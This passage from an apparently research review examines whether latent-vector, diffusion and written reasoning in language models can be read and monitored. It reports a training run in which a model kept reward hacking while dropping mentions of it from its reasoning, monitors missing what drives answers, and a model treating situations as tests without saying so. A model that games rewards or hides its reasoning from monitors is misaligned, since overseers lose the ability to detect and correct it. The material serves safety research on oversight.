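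The decoder can also write the steps as sentences, but it then receives the question along with the vectors. The question supplies units, names and wording that the compact notation leaves out. The compact version is a better guide to what the vectors contain, since a detail in the sentences may have come from the question.

#### Exact reconstruction did not make better vectors

Ouali and colleagues trained 66 encoder-decoder pairs with different settings, then trained a reasoning model on the vectors from each. The share of solutions that a pair reproduced exactly was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the reasoning model's decoded solutions (−0.12). For example, going from 8 vectors to 32 raised exact reconstruction from 96.8% to 99.4% but lowered the share of correct answers from 47.1% to 25.4%. They argue that more precise vectors are harder to predict because the model has to generate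 every detail the vectors preserve.

They got better results by corrupting the encoder's input and the vectors during training, as Shao and colleagues did in a different system. Without this, neighbouring vectors decoded into different solutions, so a slightly wrong prediction could keep the right plan but change its numbers. Reconstruction tests on real sentences therefore can't show which encoder would give the most reliable predicted plans.

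#### The reading test

To test whether people could read the FLaRe vectors, Ouali and colleagues decoded them for 1,319 mathematics problems and checked whether the decoded text contained every intermediate result of a reference solution in the right order. It did for 46.0% of the problems after the first stage of training and for 48.6% after a second stage, which trained the model on its own solutions that had reached the correct answer.

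For comparison, the vectors of three other latent models were read through the logit lens. CODI passed on 38.5% of the problems. Coconut, whose training gradually replaces written steps with vectors, passed on 19.1%, and PCCoT, which refines all its vectors together, passed on 7.8%. The criterion was easier for these models because only the first token of each number had to match. Random numbers passed in at most 0.3% of cases.

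A pass rate of about half understates how readable the FLaRe vectors are, because the test also fails a vector that decodes perfectly into a wrong solution, or into a correct solution using different steps from the reference. After the second stage, the decoded steps reached the right answer on 62.6% of the problems. Since a pass requires the right final result, roughly three in four of the correct decoded solutions also matched the reference step by step.

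Decoding the vectors takes time, and latent reasoning is meant to save time. With two refinement steps, FLaRe answered a question in 68 milliseconds, compared with 267 for a model that wrote its reasoning. Decoding adds about 500 milliseconds, so checking every answer would take longer than having the model write its steps. An operator could decode only a sample, or decode later, but would then be unable to stop a bad answer in time.

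The fastest setting, a single refinement step, is also the hardest to inspect. The model's own answers were right 56.7% of the time but the decoded solutions only 36.6%, so the model could evidently work from a rough vector that the decoder turned into a wrong solution. With 20 steps, the decoded solutions were right 62.6% of the time and the model's answers 59.1%, so in some cases the vectors contained the right solution and the model failed to use it.

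### Testing whether the answer follows the decoded steps

Readable steps are useful to a monitor only if they affect the answer. Researchers can test this in written reasoning by changing one step and checking whether the answer changes. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that this test doesn't work directly on latent reasoning, because the steps aren't separate items that a person can edit and the relevant information is often spread over several vectors.

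Ouali and colleagues tested whether a model follows its vectors by using pairs of questions that differ in one number. Suppose Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21. In the paired question Ann is 8, so the answer is 19. They took the vectors that the model generated for the second question and inserted them while it was answering the first. If it answered 19, it had followed the vectors, and if it answered 21, it had ignored them and worked from the question.

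Over 824 pairs, a model with written reasoning followed the inserted steps 97% of the time. FLaRe followed its vectors on 39.7% of pairs after the first stage and 37.3% after the second, CODI on 31.8%, PCCoT on 27.7% and Coconut on 7.3%. Many of these failures happened because the vectors contained a wrong solution, so the researchers also calculated the rates for only the pairs where the model could solve both questions unaided. On those pairs, FLaRe followed its vectors 91.4% of the time after the first stage and 76.1% after the second, CODI 68.4% and Coconut 19.2%.

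They then combined this with reading, using the pairs in which the changed number also affected an intermediate result. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

| Model | The answer follows the inserted vectors | The decoded steps show the inserted values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, first stage | 44.1 | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 44.1 | 81.5 | 41.8 |
| CODI | 40.3 | 24.8 | 16.1 |
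| PCCoT | 34.9 | 32.7 | 13.5 |
| Coconut | 8.9 | 44.7 | 6.4 |

When FLaRe's answer followed the inserted vectors, the decoded steps showed the new values in more than 90% of cases. For CODI and PCCoT the figure was about 40%, so a monitor reading their vectors would usually have missed what determined the answer. Coconut's vectors showed the new values fairly often, but its answers rarely followed them.

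Even with FLaRe, decoded values that matched the paired question led to the paired answer only about half the time. Ouali and colleagues attribute most of the remaining cases to a mistake later in the decoded solution. If so, the answer may often have followed the flawed solution, and this test does not count those cases.

The second stage of training raised the accuracy of FLaRe's answers from 55.3% to 59.1%, but it also made the model rely less on its vectors. Given the vectors of an unrelated question, the model still answered correctly 21.6% of the time, up from 5.9% after the first stage. Training that rewards correct results can therefore weaken the link between a planning model's plan and its output, as it did here even though the vectors remained as readable as before.

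### Two views of readable vectors

Two studies from June 2026 examined Coconut and CODI and came to nearly opposite conclusions about readable content in their vectors.

#### Reconstructing and steering the steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that the vectors are compressed but faithful versions of written reasoning steps. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are larger than the models in the other experiments. For 1,000 mathematics problems, they collected the model's reasoning vectors and its hidden states at the end of each written step. They then fitted a linear map (multiplication by a fixed table of numbers) to predict the hidden state of a written step from the matching vectors.

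Mapping the vectors raised their cosine similarity to the hidden states by 0.61. When the researchers passed the unmapped vectors through the model's output layer, the most probable token was right 38% of the time.

The linear map produces another hidden state, so a person would still need a decoder to turn it into text. Unmapped vectors are also a weak baseline. Because all the problems are of the same kind, a map could score well by predicting what their steps have in common. A stronger baseline would predict the step from the question alone, or from a model that had never learned latent reasoning.

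Chang and colleagues also changed the vectors and counted how often the final answer changed.

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Removed all the reasoning vectors | 10.7% |
| Kept only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Turned an early vector towards an answer-supporting direction | 21.5% |
| Nudged an early vector in the direction that makes the correct answer more probable | 24.1% |
| Replaced the vectors with those from another problem | 2.5% |
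| Replaced written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

The small targeted changes show that the vectors can influence the answer. But almost nine in ten answers stayed the same when the vectors were removed, and replacing them with another problem's vectors had even less effect. Chang and colleagues interpret the replacement test as evidence that the vectors carry a reasoning plan from one problem to another, because 48.3% of the replacements shifted the model toward the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. These shifts were tiny, though, and rarely changed the answer.

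They then used what they had learned to adjust the vectors while the models solved new problems. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in every combination of model, task and method, which is some evidence that the directions they found are meaningful. However, the gains are small, and they are harder to trust because the settings may have been chosen on the test problems. For the model on which they tuned the adjustments, they report identical accuracies on the tuning and test sets.

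#### Checking the patterns against controls

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, asked whether the readable patterns also appear in models that could not be reasoning in the supposed way. They used GPT-2 small and repeated the work on Llama-3.2-1B. One control had the same training schedule as Coconut, but its reasoning vectors were fixed tokens learned in training, so it could not feed the result of one step into the next. Another was a variant of Coconut that mixed up the training schedule.

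Earlier researchers had reported that on logic puzzles, Coconut seemed to consider several paths at once and gradually settle on the right one. On arithmetic, researchers using the logit lens had found the intermediate results of the calculation in CODI's vectors, as if the model were using them as a scratchpad.

The controls reproduced much of this. The model with fixed tokens showed the same narrowing of paths as Coconut on the logic puzzles, and in the GPT-2 versions its vectors matched intermediate results in arithmetic more often than CODI's did. A model trained only to write its reasoning also showed part of CODI's pattern when forced to use vectors. A monitor could therefore find what looks like reasoning in a model's vectors even when the model did not do that reasoning.

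Aswal and colleagues then removed the vectors and measured accuracy again. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with the vectors, then without them.

| Model | GPT-2: logic | GPT-2: arithmetic | Llama: logic | Llama: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 33.2 / 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 44.6 / 23.5 |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 26.8 / 3.9 |
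| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 51.7 / 49.4 |

Vectors can have readable content but little influence on the answer, most clearly in the logic puzzles. There, Coconut's vectors appeared to show a search for the right path, but removing them made almost no difference. In arithmetic, most models needed their vectors, though the mixed-schedule version of GPT-2 did better without them. The Llama version lost a little accuracy when its vectors were removed, even though the logit lens found almost nothing readable in them.

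A model that can answer without its vectors may still use them when they are present, because it may have more than one way to solve a problem. Aswal and colleagues therefore looked for the directions in each vector that the answer was most sensitive to. On the logic puzzles, GPT-2 had between 11 and 37 such directions per vector, out of 768. Removing them left accuracy unchanged, but strongly amplifying them changed more of the answers of Coconut and the fixed-token model than amplifying random directions did. The researchers conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that a monitor should find the parts of a vector that affect the answer before trying to interpret them.

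They acknowledge that strong changes can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, so such tests don't prove how the model normally works. Their models are small, with at most seven reasoning positions, and each learned a single task.

#### What the disagreement is about

The measurements in the two studies are largely compatible. Both teams could change answers by altering the vectors, and both found cases where removing the vectors changed little. Aswal and colleagues found a larger effect of removal in arithmetic, but their models were smaller and may have been less able to answer from the question alone. The teams disagree about how much a successful reading of the vectors proves. The evidence favours Aswal and colleagues on this point, because Chang and colleagues had no control model for their linear map. The paired questions in the flow-matching study also support Aswal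 and colleagues, since Coconut's vectors showed the inserted values five times as often as its answers followed them. The FLaRe results show that training vectors with a decoder can bring these two rates much closer together.

The planning LCM could have the same problem as Coconut on the logic puzzles. A plan concept might decode into a sensible description of the next paragraph because the preceding sentences make its topic obvious, and the model might write the same paragraph without the plan concept. To test this, Barrault and colleagues could delete the plan concept, or swap in one from another document, and check how much the paragraph changes. A token model with a written outline needs the same test.

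## Observations of existing models: plans decoded from activations and reasoning written in text

The controlled comparisons used small models that researchers had trained to behave in a particular way. Models that companies release for ordinary use seldom produce a vector plan, but their activations may contain information about text they have not written yet. If a program can turn that information into sentences, people could read a plan that the model never wrote. The alternative is to read the reasoning that the model does write, which may leave out something important.

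### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested how much information about a paragraph can be decoded from a model's activations before the model writes it. By their definition, a model plans a paragraph if such information can be decoded. They note that this test can mislead, because a powerful decoder may work out a likely next paragraph by itself, and a decoder that finds nothing may just be a poor decoder.

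They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Another model had turned educational web pages into writing assignments, each with a title, a vague list of topics and a length. Llama wrote a text for each of a million assignments, about ten million paragraphs in all. The team saved its activations at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried to recover the next paragraph in two ways:

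- **Through a sentence vector.** Using 100,000 examples, they trained a linear map from the activations of the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers to the SONAR vector of the next paragraph. The SONAR decoder then turned the predicted vector into text.
- **Through a blank copy of the model.** They gave a second copy of Llama a prompt with nothing in it but a blank line, replaced its activations there with the saved ones, and let it write up to 128 tokens. This needs no training.

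For comparison, they had a blank copy write without any saved activations, and had Llama write the paragraph again with all the preceding text. As intermediate comparisons, they gave a blank copy the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph and had it continue. Even a few tokens can reveal the subject, as in one paragraph that begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is".

An embedding model measured how similar each result was to the real paragraph, and GPT-4o-mini graded the match in subject and detail. A dash marks a figure missing from the paper.

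| Source of the text | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | At least basic shared details | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank copy, nothing revealed | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Blank copy, first five tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| Blank copy with Llama's activations | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Predicted SONAR vector, decoded | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
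| Llama with all the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations give about as much information about the upcoming text as seeing its first five to ten tokens. The decoded vectors gave a related subject more often than revealing ten tokens, which did so only 51% of the time, but they did much worse on specific facts than revealing five tokens. The blank copy with Llama's activations recovered supporting facts five times as often as the SONAR route, so some detail in the activations was lost in passing through the sentence vector.

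#### Which details go wrong

The paper prints five randomly chosen examples. Four of them show the range of errors.

| Content of Llama's paragraph | Text decoded from the predicted vector |
|---|---|
| A poetry conference in Toronto in May 2015, with over 200 participants | A poetry conference in Cologne in 2019, on its 35th anniversary |
| Finding your migraine triggers in order to have fewer migraines | Understanding "your migraine disorders" in order to prevent symptoms |
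| How startups, investors and crowdfunding platforms are preparing for new rules | New rules on investing, which will bring "greater transparency and transparency" |
| A company president's remarks about a new self-storage building, naming two firms | "We are looking forward to the opening of the new premises", twice |

The general subject survives in all four, while names, dates and places vanish or change. The conference is the most troubling case because the decoded text is wrong on every point but as specific as the original, so a reader would have no reason to doubt details such as Cologne. For the same paragraph, the blank copy with Llama's activations wrote a template, "The [Year] conference, held on [Date] at [Location]", which at least shows that the details are missing. But the blank copy sometimes missed the subject completely, writing about sleep instead of migraine and about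 quantum computing instead of investment rules.

We can't tell from these results why Toronto is missing from the decoded text. The linear map may have missed it, or SONAR may have blurred it, as it often does with long passages. Llama also may not have chosen a city until it sampled that word. When Llama rewrote paragraphs with the full text available, about a fifth of them had different supporting facts from the original. Some details were therefore not fixed until Llama wrote them, and no decoder could have read them in advance.

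#### A plan or just the topic of the document

The activations at a blank line also contain information about the assignment and the text so far. A map that only recovered "this document is about a poetry conference" would usually get the next paragraph's subject roughly right, even if the activations contained no plan for that paragraph. The blank-copy comparisons don't rule this out, because the blank copy had no information about the document. A stronger control would predict the next paragraph's vector from the prompt and the previous paragraph alone.

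A smaller experiment in the paper partly answers this question. The team had Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture. They applied the blank-copy method to activations at each token around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it. So the activations at the break reflect what comes next as well as what came before. But the instructions specified both topics in advance, so the model may only have had to look up the next one.

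In another test they mixed the activations from two runs, one about to move on to kidney disease and the other to monster trucks. The layers between about 60% and 80% of the way through the network had the most influence on which topic came next. An inspector would therefore know where in the network to look, but on this evidence would learn almost nothing about the next paragraph by decoding the activations ten tokens before the end of the current one.

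### Decoding an outline of the whole text

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to read a plan for the entire document from Llama's activations at the end of the prompt. They had a larger Llama model summarize each finished text as an outline of four or five points, encoded the outline with SONAR, and trained a linear map to predict the resulting vector from those activations.

Of the decoded outlines, 54% matched the real ones at least moderately in subject, but only 24% shared even minimal details with them. An outline about student loans, with points on federal and private loans and the consequences of default, was decoded as "1st Grade School Expenditure", followed by "Increased Expenditure" over and over. One about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about three and a half feet tall, was decoded as an outline about "small-scale dinosaurs". The decoded version of an outline about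 waterfowl omitted every species named in the original.

The paper offers two explanations for the failure, that a model this small does not plan whole documents or that a linear map can't find the plan, and leans towards the first. SONAR may also have caused some of the failure. Its encoder was trained on single sentences, which are very different from a ten-line outline, and the repeated lines look like a decoding error. The comparison outlines came from another language model with access to the full text, and the paper gives no score for outlines that were only encoded and decoded with SONAR. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to Llama.

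Asking a model like this to write an outline produces a far better one than decoding an outline from its activations.

### Forecasting another model's paragraphs

An LCM can also make forecasts without access to the activations. In a small exploratory project, researchers trained LCMs to predict, paragraph by paragraph, what Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would write. The idea was that a monitor could forecast harmful text and stop the model before it wrote any.

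Meta had released the LCM's training code but no trained model, so the researchers trained their own smaller versions of the regression LCM. The data had a million samples, each with a prompt and up to 19 paragraphs by Llama. SONAR encoded every paragraph as one vector, and the LCM learned to predict the next vector from the earlier ones. The researchers scored each predicted vector by its cosine similarity to the vector of the actual next paragraph.

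The best model averaged 0.54, one 48 times smaller averaged 0.53, and an ordinary token model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, averaged 0.51. Forecasts were better for near paragraphs than distant ones. From the prompt alone, the LCM scored 0.78 on the first paragraph, which was often just a title that the prompt had specified. Llama itself, generating a fresh text with more randomness, scored 0.91 on that paragraph, but the LCM generally scored higher on later paragraphs.

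A score of 0.53 means that the predicted and true vectors point about 58 degrees apart. It is hard to say how much content that represents, because the researchers compared the LCM with two language models but did not report the baseline similarity between unrelated paragraphs. The large and small models scored almost the same, which suggests that much of the score comes from something easy to learn, such as the usual order of parts in this kind of document.

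The LCM may have outscored Llama because averaging between plausible continuations raises this score, just as it gave the regression LCM its low distances in the earlier tests. A second text from Llama is a good answer to the prompt, but it contains particular content, and the score falls when that content differs.

Most importantly, similarity scores barely reflect the details an inspector cares about. In the ParaScopes results, the decoded SONAR vectors scored higher on similarity than both the five revealed tokens and the blank copy with Llama's activations, but they scored 3% on supporting facts, against 17% for the tokens and 15% for the blank copy. A forecast of this quality might warn that a text is heading towards explosives, but it could not confirm that a planned text gives the right dose of a medicine.

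### Reading between the steps of DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a language model that Google released in June 2026, starts with a canvas of random tokens and revises all of them at each step instead of writing from left to right. It usually takes 12 to 16 steps, and at most 48. For longer texts, it finishes one canvas, adds it to the prompt and begins another. Between steps it passes on the current tokens, which are readable, and one vector for each position, which can't be read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, investigates whether those vectors contain hidden information.

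They measured the problem with opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation from one readable point to the next. If the vectors count as unreadable, the chain runs through all the steps, and its estimated upper limit is 608,016 units at the maximum of 48 steps. DiffusionGemma is based on Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary token model with a figure of 21,235, so DiffusionGemma could run a chain of unreadable computation 28.6 times as long. If the vectors count as readable, DiffusionGemma's figure drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

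#### Squeezing the vectors into a few tokens

Each vector is a weighted average of the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

s = Σ p(v) · e(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the model currently gives token v for that position, and e(v) is that token's embedding. If the model gives "villain" 70% and "brother" 30%, the vector is 0.7 · e(villain) + 0.3 · e(brother). An auditor can list the likely tokens at each position, but the many thousands of unlikely ones also shift the vector a little and could carry information.

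Engels and colleagues removed that possibility by keeping only the likely tokens and giving the rest a uniform value. On coding, mathematics and science questions, the altered model did as well as the original when they kept the eight most probable tokens at each position, and also when they kept every token with a probability above 3% (at most 33 tokens). The model therefore did not need the small probabilities for these tasks.

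They then checked whether the remaining tokens made sense to a reader. On 800 real user prompts, they compared the tokens with more than 3% probability to the final text. A token passed if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a final token at the same position or up to ten places away. Even in the first steps, more than 85% passed, so most of what passes between steps is a guess at nearby words. The criterion is generous, since a comma or "the" will match something within ten places in almost any text. With the rule that kept eight tokens, many failed in the later steps, when the model was nearly certain of one token and the other seven were probably noise. The team cannot rule out some reasoning hidden in them.

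#### Steps that the final text leaves out

Some of DiffusionGemma's behaviour looks much like planning. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model had roughly set the length of its answer after one step, before it had settled most of the words. It predicted that positions from about the 55th token onwards would be empty, and the final answer was 50 tokens long. When it wrote code, it often settled the main logic first and filled in the variables and comments above it later. An auditor can see all of this in the intermediate steps.

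The finished text can also mislead a reader about the order in which the model worked. When asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then give its reasons, the model first wrote 9, worked out the reasons, and then changed the answer to 8 (the right count if 400 is excluded). The finished text reads as though the model had reached 8 before working out the reasons. At an earlier step, the model had also held two versions of the sentence at once, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer.

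In the most informative case, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, then replaced it with "Gold". The answer depended on the 3 but did not contain it, so a reader would miss this step in the finished text but could see it in the intermediate tokens.

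#### The verdict

Engels and colleagues also ran published tests in which a monitor reads a model's full output and has to infer something about how the model reached its answer. In some tests, the researchers change the input and the monitor has to detect that the change affected the reasoning. In others, every correct solution includes a known step, such as a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find it. Monitors did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder.

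The team calls the results reassuring at face value but has several reservations. The test texts ran over many canvases, and only finished tokens pass from one canvas to the next, so the model may be harder to monitor within a single canvas. The one public test for misbehaviour, such as cheating on an impossible coding task, was uninformative because DiffusionGemma never cheated. Monitoring the intermediate steps would require giving the monitor much longer inputs. Above all, the result may depend on how this model was built. Its vectors consist of word embeddings, and the team warns that a different design, or heavy training on outcomes, could make a later model's vectors much more opaque.

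That last reservation limits what we can learn from the audit about an LCM. A SONAR vector is not an average of word embeddings, so listing likely tokens would not work on it. An auditor can still use the same method, forcing the vectors through a form that people can read and measuring how much performance the model loses. For an LCM, that would mean decoding and re-encoding every sentence.

### When written reasoning stops mentioning the problem

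Current chat models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes what happens to such reasoning when training puts pressure on it. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied accidentally to the model's written reasoning. The affected run was small and, as Cheng (2026) quotes from the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, "not part of any production model", so its results are not figures for Gemini 4 Argon itself.

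During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the words associated with hacking would have concluded that the penalty was working.

A rough calculation shows how these changes combine. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number rose by 26%, as the telltale features did. The reasoning would have mentioned 89 of the 100 shortcuts at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the warning words fell by more than half.

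Google also analysed a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, so that training no longer put direct pressure on it. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The reasoning remained readable, and nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in it at the end. But a reader could no longer assume that nothing was wrong just because the reasoning mentioned no problem. The same could happen to a written outline. If a developer penalized outlines that mention a private individual, the model might learn to leave the name out of the outline and put it in the text anyway. A vector plan doesn't prevent this, because a penalty on the decoded sentence would reward any vector that decodes to a harmless sentence,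 whatever else the vector contains. For either kind of plan, the check that still works is to compare the plan with the finished text.

Models may also differ in how far they can shape their reasoning on request. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control its written reasoning, and that Gemini models generally outscore OpenAI's. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the benchmark did not exist yet. A high score makes the written reasoning weaker evidence of what happened inside the model, though it does not show that the model hides anything.

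### Translating activations into text

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any penalty, because a more capable model needs less of it. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave this as one reason the company's interpretability team had changed its priorities (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but it now gives more weight to research that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly.

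Natural language autoencoders turn a hidden state into a description and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model treated some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output, so a reader of its written reasoning would miss it. The team checked such findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. In a separate exercise, automated auditors had to find what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with access to the descriptions did better.

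These descriptions share a weakness with sentences decoded from SONAR vectors. Training rewards a description if the second network can rebuild the hidden state from it, and the objective does not require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the team tested, but a fluent description can still contain a claim that the activations do not support.

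Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
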